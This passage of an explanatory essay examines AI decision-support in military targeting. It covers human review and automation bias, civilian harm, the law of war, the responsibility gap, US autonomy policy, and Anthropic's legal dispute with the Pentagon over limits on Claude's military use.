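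B. also defended the machine, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Tired and grieving people make bad judgements, so a fair test has to compare the machine with them rather than with an ideal reviewer.

The US Air Force made a comparison of that kind in 2025 in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force described the second, which ended in September, as a study of how AI could help operators decide faster and better. Henley, writing for the Air Force, gives initial results from the third. In Las Vegas, seven teams, six of them from industry, worked with American, Canadian and British operators on a simulated battle. The task was to draw up courses of action, such as a bomber's route and the refuelling and reconnaissance to support it.

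People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI systems took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%, though this compares the best machine with typical human performance. Henley does not give a score for people and machines working together, although the experiment's name refers to such teamwork.

The results provide very little evidence about automation bias. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, began as a sceptic and came to trust the tools more after finding that some of their plans were "about 80% solutions". That trust is healthy as long as the operator keeps fixing the other 20%. To test whether operators do, the organisers would have to plant bad plans among the good ones and count how many the operators caught, and Henley reports no such trial.

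The experiment also cannot show how reviewers would behave in combat. Nobody dies in a simulation, and the organisers had to add the weather by hand. More importantly, they could score a plan on fuel, timing and risk, but a valid plan can still send the bomber to the wrong building. An officer looking at a name on Lavender's list has no known correct answer to check it against.

### Whether speed saves civilians

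The number of civilians killed depends on the harm done by each strike and on the number of strikes. Israel hit about three times as many targets a day in late 2023 as in 2021. The harm per strike would have had to fall by more than two-thirds just to keep the daily total level, but the officers say the army loosened its limits instead. Ben Daniel sees this as part of an older pattern in which Israeli bombs killed more people who were not the intended targets as they became more accurate, because precision became an argument for using more force.

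Supporters could still cite Sariel's theory that hitting more targets every day ends a war sooner, but the war in Gaza does little to support it. The National was still investigating strikes there 21 months into the war, and by February 2026 Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths. However, Sariel had Hezbollah in mind, and one war is not enough to refute the theory.

AI can be used to find a few targets rather than many. In March 2026 Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) about a classified platform that searches data from sources such as hacked street cameras and payment systems for clues to the movements of Iran's leaders. A list of a country's leaders is short enough for analysts to study every name on it. In the wider campaign against Iran, however, commanders faced "a greater pressure to create targets more quickly", Noah Sylvia of RUSI told The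 National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026).

The worst known error of that campaign shows how hard it is to tell how much of the harm AI caused. On 28 February 2026, a US cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that found US intelligence maps did not show that the site, once part of a military base, had long been in civilian use. The association also says the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and the association considers AI's role unclear.

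Better records would help settle the argument, but the US military says it cannot tell which of its strikes relied on machine learning. It gave that answer to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, and The Independent, which had asked about Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student whom a US air strike killed in Iraq in February 2024. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

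## Who answers for a strike that a machine suggested

Brigadier General Y.S. calls the targets that his human-machine team produces "mutual decisions". The phrase is harmless if he means only that the person and the machine both contributed, since a map also contributes to a strike. But people who make a decision together normally share the blame for it, and a machine cannot take a share. No court can try it, and it has no money to compensate a victim's family. If part of the blame goes to the machine, no person carries that part. His footnote to the phrase cites a business book, *Human + Machine*, and no legal source.

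In chapter 4 he asks, "Are we going to take human lives based on AI?" He then asks whether to attack a target with people in it "just because machine-learning decided" that the time and place were right. Here the machine makes the decision, which he denied in chapter 3. The word "just" suggests that he wants a further reason to attack, but he does not say what it should be, while the law of war is more specific.

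### What the approving officer has to establish

The main rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Israel and the United States never ratified it, but both accept its core principles as binding custom.

Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at fighters, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. A building counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage. The person approving a target therefore needs good reason to believe this particular house or man qualifies. A high score means the house resembles known targets, which may or may not be enough. The protocol requires an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one.

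Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The officer has to know roughly who is inside the target and what the strike would achieve. Software can estimate the number of people, but weighing their lives against the advantage is a moral judgement with no agreed formula. A fixed allowance of civilian deaths per target, which officers have said was used in Gaza, cannot replace that judgement, because some targets matter much more than others.

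Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off the strike if the target turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. A 20-second check may be all that is feasible when rockets are about to launch, but it is hard to defend when the target is a man asleep at home and the army had officers who could have looked for longer.

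The law judges a strike by the information reasonably available at the time, so a strike can kill the wrong people without being unlawful. War crimes usually also require intent. After the 2015 air strike on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators found that the personnel had not known they were attacking a hospital. AI is therefore not always the reason that nobody is prosecuted for a strike.

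### One mistaken strike

AI's part in the Minab school strike remains unclear, so this section uses an invented case. A system gives a farmhouse a score of 83 out of 100 as a likely rocket store, because a phone that once belonged to a fighter is there every night and a lorry comes before dawn. But the fighter had given the phone to his cousin, and the lorry collects milk. The strike kills the cousin and five relatives.

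| Who | What they knew | What they could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The score, and the phone and lorry records behind it | When the fighter last used the phone |
| Approving officer | The analyst's recommendation and an estimate of who was inside | Whether any evidence from outside the system pointed to rockets |
| Commander | The time allowed for each file and the error rate in trials | Whether earlier strikes had hit what the files described |
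| Developer | The model's results on test data | Whether it worked in places where phones often change hands |
| State | The contract, the rules and complaints about earlier strikes | Everything above, and it could have stopped using the system |

The analyst could have caught the mistake most easily. If he had time to look up the phone's history and didn't, much of the fault is his. If his orders gave him no time, the commander who wrote them is mainly at fault. The approving officer may think he has two sources, the machine and the analyst, when both relied on the same phone record.

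Suppose trials showed that one in ten of the machine's suggestions was wrong. A commander who orders 1,000 strikes from the list can expect about 100 mistakes, while each approving officer can honestly believe that his own target is one of the 900 correct ones. Because the law applies to each attack separately, the commander, who has the best view of the total harm, is the furthest from any one decision being judged.

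The developer had never heard of the farmhouse. His duty was to test the model honestly and tell the buyer where it failed, and he would be partly to blame if he hid a known weakness. The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and it must pay compensation if they break the law, even when no individual is guilty of a crime. But if everyone made a reasonable mistake, the state can argue that nobody broke the law and that it owes the family no compensation.

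### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in a 2004 article, *The responsibility gap*. He argued that people can fairly be blamed for what a machine does only if they can control it or predict its actions. A machine that learns changes with its data, so neither its maker nor its user can fully predict what it will do, and nobody can fairly be blamed for some of its actions.

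In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. The programmer may have warned the buyer that the weapon could make mistakes. The officer who sent it out did not choose what it attacked, and the weapon cannot be punished. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

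Defenders of decision support reply that their systems leave a person responsible for the strike, where Sparrow found no one. The software suggests a target, and the officer who accepts the suggestion answers for it. Defenders also argue that commanders have always relied on informants whose reasoning they could not inspect.

This reply is mostly right, although its usual name, command responsibility, is misleading. That legal doctrine makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine does not apply unless a human subordinate committed one. The duty of precaution does cover decision support, and it applies directly to whoever plans or approves the attack.

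Suppose the system shows the officer a score of 83 and no reasons. If a drone then films men carrying rockets into the barn, he does not need to know why the system chose the farmhouse, because the film is good evidence on its own. If he has only the score, he cannot verify the target. If he approves it anyway, the failure is his or that of whoever ordered him to trust the scores. Matthias's point about prediction does not excuse him, because he can notice that he has no other evidence without foreseeing the machine's error.

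The responsibility gap is real in a less obvious case, where a strike kills six people although nobody in the chain was careless. The officer asks for confirmation and receives a second report that looks independent, but it comes from software that used the same phone data. He has no way to discover this, and the developer tested the software honestly. A lying informant could cause the same deaths, but a hidden flaw in software can affect thousands of files before anyone notices.

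Commanders can prevent much of the responsibility gap before the first strike by testing the system under local conditions, keeping some intelligence sources separate from it and recording what each officer saw. The US military says it cannot tell which strikes relied on machine learning, and a military in that position has created the gap itself.

### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

The best-known US policy in this area is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must approve most new weapons of this kind. The directive has never banned them, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its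 Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the earlier version did not require a human in the loop either.

The directive only partly covers decision support. It also deals with semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected but may have functions that point out or rank possible targets. It therefore covers a targeting aid built into a missile launcher. It does not clearly cover a separate program that produces a list at headquarters, even though people may be killed because they are on that list.

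CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software kill chain itself as a weapon system. That would bring the farmhouse software under rules written for weapons, which is a good reason to do it. But it is difficult to decide which software to include, since a headquarters also uses maps, translation tools and personnel databases to prepare strikes. A workable test might be whether the software nominates or ranks targets.

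On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The 2023 text applies until a replacement takes effect. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rapid update could put US troops and allies at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for tighter definitions because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "agentic warfare" interchangeably. Those definitions are more important under the new targeting doctrine because it allows for AI that starts some steps itself.

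The International Committee of the Red Cross also treats autonomous weapons and decision-support software differently. Since 2021 it has called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people, with strict limits on the rest. It says decision-support software should assist the people who make legal judgements and never replace them, but it does not seek to ban it. Its proposed treaty would therefore not have stopped the farmhouse strike.

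Most international talks have the same limit. States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so one government can block them. The convention's expert group had until the review conference in November 2026 to finish its work, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a treaty by the end of that year. States also held consultations in New York in May 2025, and that November a General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 for further work, with the United States and Russia among those against. International forums still have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

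A separate series of summits covers military AI more widely, including decision support. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed non-binding principles that affirmed human responsibility. The United States and China did not sign.

In chapter 6, Brigadier General Y.S. supports building a system of laws and ethics for AI, but worries that China and Russia could sign the rules and then do whatever they want. The worry is reasonable, because inspectors can count missiles but would struggle to establish how long a foreign officer looked at a file. But it is a weak reason for having no rules, since the duty to spare civilians still applies when an enemy ignores it. So far the larger obstacle has been that powerful states, including the United States, refuse to sign at all.

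### May a supplier limit military use?

A developer can also try to prevent misuse through its contract, as Anthropic did when it supplied its language model Claude to the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military used the model.

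In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label.

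Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Developers often know a model's weaknesses better than buyers do, so their warnings deserve attention.

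The Pentagon's argument was about control. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses. This is fair, because a commander who will answer for an operation should not have to argue over a contract during it. But "all lawful uses" is a weak safeguard where the law is unsettled.

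The two sides disagreed less about decision support than one might think from their quarrel. Anthropic's limit concerned lethal autonomous warfare, while the Maven Smart System used Claude to help process targets for people to approve. An officer who approved the farmhouse as a target after only a glance would probably have stayed within Anthropic's terms.

The courts have split over the punishment. On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. The court also said the Pentagon was free to choose its own supplier.

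A separate designation, under a 2018 procurement law, went to the federal appeals court in Washington. The court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach". If being a black box makes a model a risk, so are the other opaque models that the Pentagon might use for targeting.

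Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

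Neither ruling prevents a supplier from proposing limits, but under the June memorandum the US government is very unlikely to accept them. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to restrict government use. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds that agencies must ensure that nobody without prior approval can disable, degrade or modify AI that US forces depend on. A government that insists on this much control over the software has a weaker case for blaming the developer when a strike goes wrong, unless the developer hid a fault.
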